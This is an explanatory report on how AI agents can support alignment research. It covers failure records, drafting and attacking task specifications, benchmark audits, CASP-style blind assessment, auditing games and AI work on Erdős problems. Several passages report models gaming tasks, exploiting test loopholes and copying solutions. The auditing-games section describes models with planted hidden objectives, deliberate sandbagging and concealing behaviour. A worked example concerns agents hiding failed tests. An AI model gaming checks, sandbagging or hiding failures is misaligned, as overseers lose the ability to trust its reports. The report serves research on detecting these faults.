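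Sharing findings could also lead agents to try the same few things. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents no distinct starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own outputs. Assigning each agent a direction prevented this. Wen and colleagues don't report whether the shared forum contributed to the convergence.

### Outlets for negative results

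Records that stay inside one project don't help other groups. Researchers can publish some failures at the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which accepts reports of unforeseen consequences in systems of agents and arguments for why a method should not be expected to work. The I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop series takes "tiny papers" of up to two pages that need only describe a challenge and the negative outcome. NeurIPS (2026) now lets main-track authors choose "Negative Results" as their contribution type. It is hard to tell how much researchers use these outlets, and no count of submissions to the new NeurIPS category seems to be public.

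Arb Research publishes an annual review of technical alignment work that also tracks "things which didn't pan out". Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so it would miss most failures that nobody wrote up.

None of these outlets suits the output of agents. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods, and nobody will write or review even a two-page paper about each failure. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, such as journals of negative results, failed because documenting failures was extra work without reward. They propose publishing research as a package of files that agents can read, containing the claims, the code, the raw results and a tree of everything the researchers tried. At the end of each working session, a program extracts the decisions and dead ends from the conversation between the researcher and the agent, and labels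 who proposed each one.

Such a package can also help reviewers. Liu and colleagues added to each of 23 packages a claim recommending an approach that the package recorded as a dead end. An automated reviewer found all 23 claims. However, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may be unable to follow long agent logs, so relying mainly on the logs could weaken human oversight. It supports publishing the packages alongside ordinary papers. This seems safer for alignment research, where people need to be able to check what the agents did.

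### Whether the records help

The experiments so far give modest support for showing agents past failures. Wang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 scientific programming tasks, and it solved 12 on the first attempt. A fresh agent with no information about the failures also solved 12, and one with a short record of the failed attempt solved 14. A record that condensed three failed attempts brought the total to 18. Agents that saw the raw code and errors from their earlier attempts solved 17, but they had one fewer attempt.

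A record of failed attempts can help, as in a task where the agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. Three attempts with neural networks ran out of time. The record included this shared cause and a recommendation to use simple linear regression, which passed.

Wang then had agents study three new questions about equations for interacting waves. They answered none without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures. But the records of failures also contained advice on what to do. According to one agent's notes, a record included a setting that had worked on identical starting conditions, and the agent used it. The result is better evidence for telling agents what to do instead than for giving them a list of failures.

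A larger study, *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), examined 181 failed attempts to fix real Python bugs. Every form of memory slightly improved the next attempt on average, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about ten percentage points, such as the five-point gain Wang found from one record. On the tests that revealed the bugs, a lesson written by a model was no better than the transcript it summarised.

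Lessons recorded without their evidence can do harm. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents in two test environments benefited more from memories of failed runs than of successful ones, and most from both. But the regression rate was highest, at just over 9%, when the system kept only short lessons from failed runs, without the evidence behind them.

Liu and colleagues ran the most relevant test for research. On five RE-Bench tasks, two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had up to eight hours and $50 to improve on the official solution. One agent read a paper-style account of that solution, and the other read a package that also included earlier failed and partly successful attempts. The researchers removed every attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

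The agent with the records made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. On one task, it settled within nine minutes on an idea that the other agent reached only after six and a half hours. On another, the agent without records tried an approach that failed, forgot about it and tried it again five and a half hours later.

On the remaining two tasks, the records seem to have held the agent back. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. The agent without records thought of compressing the input, which no record mentioned, while the agent with records kept to a design they recommended. When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with records did better on both. They suggest that records help most when an agent could not have found a better approach by itself. Two tasks are not much evidence,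 but if this is right, records written for today's agents will become less useful as agents improve.

### Warnings that agents ignore or trust too long

Agents may repeat a failed experiment despite a written warning. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using agents to improve Amazon's book recommendations. One system's instructions included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting and should not be tested again. The agents tested it at least six times, reasoning that this time the context was different.

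That reasoning is sometimes correct, so a ban on all repeats would be too strict. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) proposes a measure that counts a proposal as a bad repeat only if it changes the same thing in the same way as a rejected trial and includes no new reason. Wang requires agents to adopt or reject each record and explain why. An agent can still invent an excuse, but a monitor can check it if the record lists what would justify another try.

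Agents can also obey a warning that no longer applies. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes about a business, one of which prohibited a discount that had lost customers. A later record withdrew the ban, but agents would see this only if they checked the note's source, and they could check only two of the notes. In the first run, agents checked the note with the ban about a fifth of the time and followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 cases. *Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar problem with successes. Agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results and missed later changes to it.

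Dating notes may not be enough to stop agents from relying on outdated ones. Nakayashiki's notes already had dates, and showing when the latest source appeared made little difference to which notes agents checked. A one-sentence instruction to check notes that rule out an option under consideration raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points in one set of notes. Agents also checked the outdated note much more often when they could look up four notes instead of two. These were business decisions, so research agents may behave differently, but the instruction is easy to add.

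In research records, the model used matters as much as the date. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning methods mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the class of model that produced it, so that later agents can discount failures that may no longer apply, and perhaps hiding some entries from stronger agents. A team could also let an entry expire when a better model appears, then rerun the experiment. At 30 minutes each, a hundred reruns would take 50 hours on one GPU.

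Records of gaming need different treatment, because a list of past tricks may give an agent ideas. But without the list, an agent may not realise that a standard technique, such as taking a majority vote, counts as gaming in this task. The specification can largely avoid both problems by stating the rule without describing the trick. For example, "Labels may come only from the teacher and the student" prohibits running the programs without mentioning past cases. The full list can go to the monitor and the test designers. A team could measure the risk of sharing the list by giving it to half of its agents and counting how often each half cheats.

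Wen and colleagues also suggest using agents' logs to train later agents. Anyone who does this should first remove or clearly label the gamed runs, since many have high scores and could otherwise look like examples to follow.

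## Drafting and checking specifications with language models

Writing specifications by hand is slow, and language models could do much of the work. They could draft candidate problems, make a vague problem precise, search the result for loopholes, and check that it still matches the original concern. The evidence is stronger for some of these jobs than for others.

### Drafting candidates

While developing the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Agents that worked from this pool made much less progress than agents that started from loose directions and developed their own concrete ideas. One reason was that a few approaches dominated the pool, as they had when agents worked without assigned directions. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. The other reason was that many ideas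 sounded principled but didn't work. Agents that had committed to these ideas wasted computing time on them instead of changing direction after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues did not confirm this pattern at full scale.

An older experiment also found that good-sounding ideas can disappoint when carried out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ideas for research on language models, 19 from researchers and 24 from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent had generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The study assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the proposals and later the finished projects from 1 to 10.

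| | Researchers' ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Between proposal and finished project, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The model's finished projects also scored lower, but with only 43 projects the difference was not significant. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had. A proposal's score mostly predicted the project's score only weakly, and the model's proposals that were rated more exciting tended to become projects that were rated less exciting. A team that kept only the most exciting of that model's ideas might have done worse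 than by choosing at random. However, all the ideas were for prompting techniques, and the model is now several generations old.

Newer models do better when they are given the results of their earlier ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 propose improvements to two training procedures, and ran the ideas automatically. Over ten rounds, building on earlier results, the models raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% with the original code to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the other task, they cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution takes 2.1 minutes. GPT-5 found better ideas when it built on earlier results than when it wrote the same number of ideas without them. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped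 improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds.

These studies tested ideas for solving a stated problem, not ways of drafting one, but two lessons probably carry over. Models should draft from deliberately different starting points, and a team is likely to learn more about a draft from a short trial run than from a reviewer's opinion.

### Making a vague problem precise

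Mathematics is the clearest target because a statement in a formal language has an exact meaning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, assembled 68 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another project had already formalised 50 of them, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but they are fairly simple, and Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and may have missed errors. Lean cannot check whether a statement matches what its author meant, and misstated versions of some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems have circulated.

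A practical test of an experiment described in English is whether a stranger can carry it out. In the 2025 study, the researchers who carried out the ideas changed an average of 3.1 details in each of the model's ideas and 2.9 in each human idea. All the changes concerned the experiments, such as the choice of dataset or the wording of a prompt, and Si and colleagues had to drop only one assigned idea for being too vague. The model was worse at judging what was practical. Six of its 24 ideas called for people to rate the outputs, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money.

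A model may also leave out details that it would infer without being told. In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics task to run, while GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. The gap may partly reflect weaker programming by GPT-5 in this setup, since it also had more trouble with its own ideas. Still, having another developer's model attempt a draft is an easy way to find what the draft omits.

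### Searching for loopholes

Published task sets are often faulty even after experts have checked them. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model has to change a piece of software, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. The table also includes FrontierMath, Epoch's set of mathematics problems.

| Task set | What reviewers examined | Faulty | What models contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
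| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, at least six engineers per task | 82 (59% of those examined, 16% of the set) | Repeated failures by OpenAI's o3 determined which tasks to examine. |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, in two separate reviews | 200 in one review, 249 in the other | An automated filter chose the 286. Agents did most of the work in the first review. |
| FrontierMath | The whole set of 350 problems | 147 (42%) | An AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems before people checked them. |

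OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the examined tasks had tests that were too strict. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out. These percentages do not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had often failed. Three experts had reviewed every task when OpenAI put the set together in 2024. People eventually found the faults, but that careful human review had missed them.

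Agents played a larger part in the second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a filter checked each task's instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then ran tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers judged each flagged task before seeing the automated analysis. The two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. Neither covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the number of faulty tasks may be higher.

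Expert mathematicians had also reviewed FrontierMath, and Epoch AI had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems in a second review of a random sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After people checked the set, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which suggests that many of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

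Models help most with finding tests that reject good answers, because a strong model's repeated failure at a task suggests that the task may be faulty. The agents did worse at finding loopholes, which are tests that accept bad answers. In SWE-bench Pro, they named tests that check too little as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding such tests, since a model that exploits one passes.

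Scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that models had been passing faulty tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are faulty, only 531 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. It could have done so by submitting an incomplete solution, guessing an unstated requirement, or finding the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

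Loopholes are easier to find by trying to score well than by only reading the specification. While developing their 2026 experiments, Si and colleagues several times caught models changing a network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. They responded by making the final test produce one word at a time and keeping its settings fixed. In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers had worked hard to remove shortcuts, but their agents found others while trying to raise their scores. A model that is looking for loopholes should therefore have a working environment and a score to raise, as well as the document.

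### Checking the match with the concern

A specification without loopholes can still describe the wrong problem. Africa thinks that a model can suggest twenty ways to formalise a concern, but that a person has to judge which one captures what matters. Africa expected this kind of help to make researchers perhaps twice as productive at formalising. Three of the five research agendas Africa's team was considering still lacked the right precise questions. But Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin" and asks readers to point out any good benchmark of formalisation.

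Some indirect evidence supports this view. When models had to choose between research proposals, the best one agreed with experienced safety researchers only 60% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that model-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. A model that reviewed specifications the same way would catch errors in how a score is computed but might miss that the score isn't worth computing.

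The audits, however, are evidence that models can judge whether two things match. An agent has to make that judgement to find that a test requires something missing from the task description, and OpenAI's agents usually agreed with the engineers about what was wrong. In FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review found errors that expert mathematicians had missed. But the agents could compare each software task with a written description and a reference solution. An open alignment problem has no reference solution, and the researcher's concern may be only partly written down.

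Wen and colleagues raise a different objection. If good research taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, trying many directions may work equally well. This is plausible when every attempt receives a score, but researchers have no score for deciding which definition of honesty to adopt. Africa says this could change with tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a formalisation. Experiments could then help researchers choose between formalisations.

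### A draft-and-attack procedure

Given these strengths and weaknesses, a team could have models write and attack specifications while a person judges the results.

1. A person writes down the concern, with a few example cases and the right verdict on each, before reading any draft. Otherwise a fluent draft may change what the person thinks the concern was.
2. One model drafts several specifications, each with a program that computes the score.
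3. A second model tries to satisfy the letter of the specification and defeat its purpose. It has to submit a result that the program can score, because a list of possible objections is harder to check.
4. A third model does the reverse and looks for good results that the program would reject. The audits suggest that this fault is common.
5. The person compares each submission with the concern, and only then reads what the models say about it.
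6. The drafting model revises the specification, and the team runs all the earlier submissions against the new version.

Suppose a team worries that coding agents hide failed tests from their users. A model proposes measuring the share of runs with a failed test whose final report contains the word "failed". The second and third models might submit the following invented results.

| Submission | Score | The person's verdict | Change to the specification |
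|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ends every report with "some tests may have failed". | 100% | Defeats the purpose, since the user learns nothing | Include runs in which every test passed, and count false alarms |
| The agent runs only the tests it expects to pass, and reports the one that fails. | 100% | Defeats the purpose | Have the evaluator run all the tests |
| The agent repairs most of the faults and reports the rest. | 100% | Serves the purpose | None |
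| The agent writes "the login test is still red". | 0% | Serves the purpose | Have a model read the reports, and check a sample by hand |

Submissions like the third need a person to judge them. A model rewarded for finding loopholes has a reason to call this one a loophole, because the agent reduced the number of failures it had to admit. But a user would be glad to have the faults repaired.

Human review time limits how many drafts a team can handle. Models can remove duplicate attacks and rerun old ones, but if they also filter which attacks a person sees, they may discard an important one.

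### When drafter, critic and solver share blind spots

The procedure works less well if one model drafts, attacks and later solves the task. Suppose the model's definition of sycophancy covers agreeing with false statements but not praising bad plans. The draft will leave out praise, the attack will not exploit the omission, and the solver's score will rise. Every check will pass unless the person notices what is missing. A loophole that no model anticipates can also cause trouble, because a solver that tries hundreds of methods may find it by accident.

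A language model checking a task description could think it is complete because the model already knows a detail that the description does not state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible as written. One needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

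Agreement between critics can also be misleading. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and a team can do the same with loopholes. If one critic finds $n_1$, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two critics find 12 and 10 loopholes, 8 of them shared, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The critics have found 14 between them, so only one seems to be left. But the formula is based on the assumption that they search independently. If there were ten more loopholes that neither critic could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 15.

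Using critics from different developers should help, although their models learn from much of the same text. A team can also test a critic by having someone hide a few loopholes in a draft and counting how many the critic finds. This test covers only loopholes that a person can invent, so the team should also run the task briefly before committing a full budget, and have someone who did not write the specification read the highest-scoring attempts.

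## Judging answers blind, as in protein structure prediction

When similar models write a task, solve it and check the answer, a mistake they share can pass every check. Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins avoid this with blind assessment. Assessors compare each prediction with a laboratory measurement that the predictors have not seen, and they do not know who made the prediction. Biologists began doing this in 1994, and AI largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020.

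### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which it needs to function in the cell. The order of the amino acids determines the shape. Biologists can easily read the order from a gene, but measuring the shape can take years. In its basic form, the protein folding problem is to work out the shape from the order.

In the early 1990s several groups seemed to be making rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says that the methods did much less well in real use, and that some groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that when researchers test a method on published structures, the known result can influence even a careful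 researcher's prediction. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. It takes place every two years.

Each round relies on protein structures that laboratories have measured, or will soon measure, but have not published. The organisers post the amino acid sequences, and entrants submit predicted structures before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements, with each group identified only by number. According to CASP (2026), assessors cannot compete in the part of the contest they judge, and groups that do not describe their methods cannot give a talk at the conference. Laboratories must keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions are in.

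The main score, GDT_TS, dates from 1998. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid in the chain (each residue) is from its true position. The score is the average of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of residues within $d$ ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a prediction puts 80 of them within 1 ångström, 120 within 2, 160 within 4 and 190 within 8. The percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 95, so the score is 68.75. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, say that a score of about 20 means a largely random model, 50 the right overall shape, and 70 a model that is accurate both overall and locally. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

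A few bad residues can dominate an average error, though it would be a simpler measure. If a prediction puts 90 of 100 residues within half an ångström of their true positions and a loose tail of ten residues 30 ångströms away, its GDT_TS is 90. Its root-mean-square error is 9.5 ångströms, and a prediction that was wrong everywhere could have the same error.

### Results up to 2020

In the first round, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. Scores improved until 2002, mainly because better search tools found more distant relatives whose structures were known, and then hardly changed until 2016. The contest was still useful in those years. In *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult told Maggie Chen that researchers would have spent years on some favourite methods if CASP had not clearly shown that they were duds.

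In 2018, leading groups used neural networks to predict the distances between residues, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first, though it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. In 2020, its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4.

The assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, and one of them remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check using a protein whose structure they had failed to solve from their X-ray data for almost ten years. They entered it as a target, and group 427 could not have looked up the answer because nobody had it. AlphaFold 2's prediction scored around 80 and was good enough for them to solve the structure, while the next best predictions scored around 55 and were poor starting points. The check also showed that higher-scoring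 predictions were more useful.

CASP's version of the problem left out much of what biologists want to know. Lupas and colleagues note that the sequence also determines the path by which a protein folds, how it moves and what it binds to, none of which AlphaFold 2 predicted. They dismiss as a matter of semantics the objection that a solution should include understanding. That is fair if the problem is to predict a structure, as CASP stated it, but even an accurate list of coordinates doesn't show why a chain folds as it does.

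### The contest since then

After 2020 the organisers dropped some categories, such as predicting which residues touch. They tried out new ones, including RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that switch between several shapes. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly in 2022.

Progress then slowed. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 groups took part in the 2024 round, which had 101 targets. Predictions for most single proteins were probably as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. For RNA, deep learning was no better than older methods, and both did badly without a similar known structure to use as a template. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to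 high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers looked for targets where current methods fail, and told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy. Choosing harder targets keeps the contest informative but makes scores harder to compare between rounds, since the average could fall even if the methods had improved. Conversely, some of the apparent progress on complexes in the 2024 round may have come from easier targets.

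The organisers presented the 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes of antibodies and their targets, which had been a major weakness. The news came from the centre itself and gives ranks without scores, so it does not show whether the field is improving again after its plateau.

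CASP offers no prize money, but running it costs a lot. NIH RePORTER's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a US government award of $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year, under a grant whose project period ended in May 2025. The 2026 round went ahead, and the contest's website still lists the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor. Google has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to other work, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*.

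### Three conditions, checked against alignment

CASP worked largely because protein structure prediction met three conditions. Alignment problems meet them unevenly.

| Condition | Protein structures | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The truth arrives later, from outside | A laboratory measures the structure, whatever the entrants predict. | Met for forecasts of an experiment's result. Not met for whether a model has a harmful goal, which no accepted measurement can settle. |
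| New cases keep coming | Laboratories supplied 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds. | New models appear often, but few have a serious fault that somebody has confirmed and kept secret. |
| The score is close to the thing wanted | Biologists can use a high-scoring structure. | Partly met for a named bad habit such as sycophancy. Doubtful for honesty in general. |

CASP has had trouble where the first condition holds only partly. Some molecules take many shapes, so a predicted shape that matches no observed one may still be real. In 2024 entrants had to predict the range of shapes of a short flexible link between two parts of a protein. The assessors compared the 35 submissions with two kinds of measurement. No submission came close to matching both, and those that fitted one kind best did not rank highly on the other. An alignment contest on what a model is trying to achieve would probably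 have a worse version of this problem, since researchers do not agree on what to measure.

The second condition is easier to meet if the organisers can make new cases themselves. For the Virtual Cell Challenge, which began in 2025, the Arc Institute reduced the activity of 300 genes in human cells and recorded the effects. It gave entrants the results for 150 genes to train on, used 50 for a public leaderboard and kept 100 for the final ranking. Alignment researchers can do something similar by planting a fault in a model. They then know the correct answer, and they can make as many cases as their training budget allows.

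### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault and others try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was, roughly, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

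Four teams that did not know the objective then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only one team in that position, bad luck or less skill could also explain the failure. Because the only model in the game had a hidden objective, the game could not measure how often the same teams would accuse a normal model of having one.

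In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models, some normal and some that deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests (sandbagging). A blue team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task restored its full performance, but this training sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants the model's full ability can still use the training without knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

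UK AISI has proposed a game that tests alignment methods directly. A red team gives a model misaligned goals, using any training data and methods within a limit on computing power. Another team then applies an alignment method without knowing what the red team did. The score is the fraction of the planted behaviour that remains, so if the model sabotaged 60% of test projects before the method was applied and 6% afterwards, the score would be a tenth. Unlike testers of a model with unknown faults, the red team knows what triggers the behaviour, so it can check whether the method removed it or only made it rarer in ordinary use.

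By 2026 researchers had begun to turn the game into a standard test for AI auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent audits each model with different sets of tools so that researchers can compare the tools. Some tools that gave useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent much, so a tool's score on its own may be a poor predictor of how well it works in an audit.

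### Planted and natural faults

One objection to all these games is that planted faults may differ from natural ones. A red team usually adds a fault with a short burst of training on a narrow subject. A natural fault could develop gradually, along with everything else the model learns, and leave fewer traces.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after narrow training. The difference in internal activity revealed the subject of the training, even when the models were reading unrelated text. An auditor who relies on this trace could find a planted fault but miss one that arose naturally. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace, so designers of auditing games can make this shortcut less useful.

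*AuditBench* varied both the behaviour and the method used to plant it. Faults planted through invented documents were easier to find than those planted through example conversations, and further training against confessing made faults even harder to find. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how the fault was planted, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate on natural faults. That rate could even be higher, because many natural faults aren't hidden the way a red team tries to hide planted ones.

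Planted faults can still help to compare auditing methods if the methods rank the same way however the faults are planted. Suppose one tool finds 70% of faults planted through documents and another finds 50%. If the order reverses for faults planted through conversations, there is little reason to expect either tool to be better on natural faults. If the first tool finds more faults however the red team plants them, that is some evidence that it will find more natural ones too.

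A more direct test would copy CASP's use of unpublished structures. AI developers sometimes discover faults in their own models during training, such as a bad habit that a model learned because of a mistake in the reward. A developer could keep the discovery secret for a few months, give auditors the faulty model along with several normal ones, and publish the answer after the auditors had reported. These faults would have arisen naturally, but the test could include only faults that developers had already found.

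## What AI systems did with lists of mathematical problems

CASP depends on laboratories keeping their answers secret, but mathematicians can publish a list of open problems and check each proof when it arrives. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website. AI systems have worked through the whole list at least once since late 2025, which gives some idea of what agents might do with a backlog of alignment problems.

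### What an entry holds

An entry in Bloom's database gives a problem's statement, its status, the papers in which Erdős raised it, and the progress others have made. Readers discuss the problem in a comment thread. Google DeepMind maintains a library with formal versions of some of the problems, written in the proof language Lean. In early 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues counted 1,179 problems in the database, 483 of them solved (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

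A problem listed as open may already be solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao thought this kind of literature search was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. He saw only isolated examples of AI making progress on hard questions.

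### Seven hundred problems in a week

In December 2025 Feng and colleagues, a team whose engineers mostly work at Google DeepMind, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia, which is built on Gemini, checks its own answers in ordinary language, and it marked 212 as possibly correct. Human mathematicians then gave a definite verdict on 200 of these and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

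| Verdict in the February 2026 version of the paper | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for a misread or faulty statement | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Most of the 50 misreadings arose because Aletheia had not been given the site's conventions, so it interpreted technical terms in a different but legitimate sense. Other statements had lost a condition when someone copied them, or were wrong in Erdős's papers. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper from which Bloom had accurately copied it.

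Of the nine answers already in the literature, Aletheia had pointed to an existing solution in five cases and worked out its own in four. Feng and colleagues found no sign in its reasoning that it had copied those four, but it may have absorbed the ideas in training. One of the problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as people found earlier work. Two of these four solve only part of a problem, and none would make a research paper by itself.

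The mathematicians had to grade about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended problem, and 50 for each one that seemed new. They found it harder to establish whether a solution already existed than to check whether it was right. Even checking involved some judgement. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, but the fifth thought one step was too loose. The others considered that step standard, and they still disagreed after debating it.

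### Problem 728

Problem 728 concerns factorials, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. It asks how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be if

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

The site stated the problem vaguely, and without further restrictions it has easy answers. For example, if $b = n$, the gap equals $a$ and the two sides are equal, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be smaller than $n$ by a fixed proportion rules this out.

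*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how AI systems solved the problem. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had devised and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, had translated into Lean. Readers of the site objected that it was unclear what Erdős had meant. They agreed on the version he had probably intended and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. It shows that the gap can be as large as any chosen multiple of $\log n$ for infinitely many $n$, with both $a$ and $b$ well below $n$.

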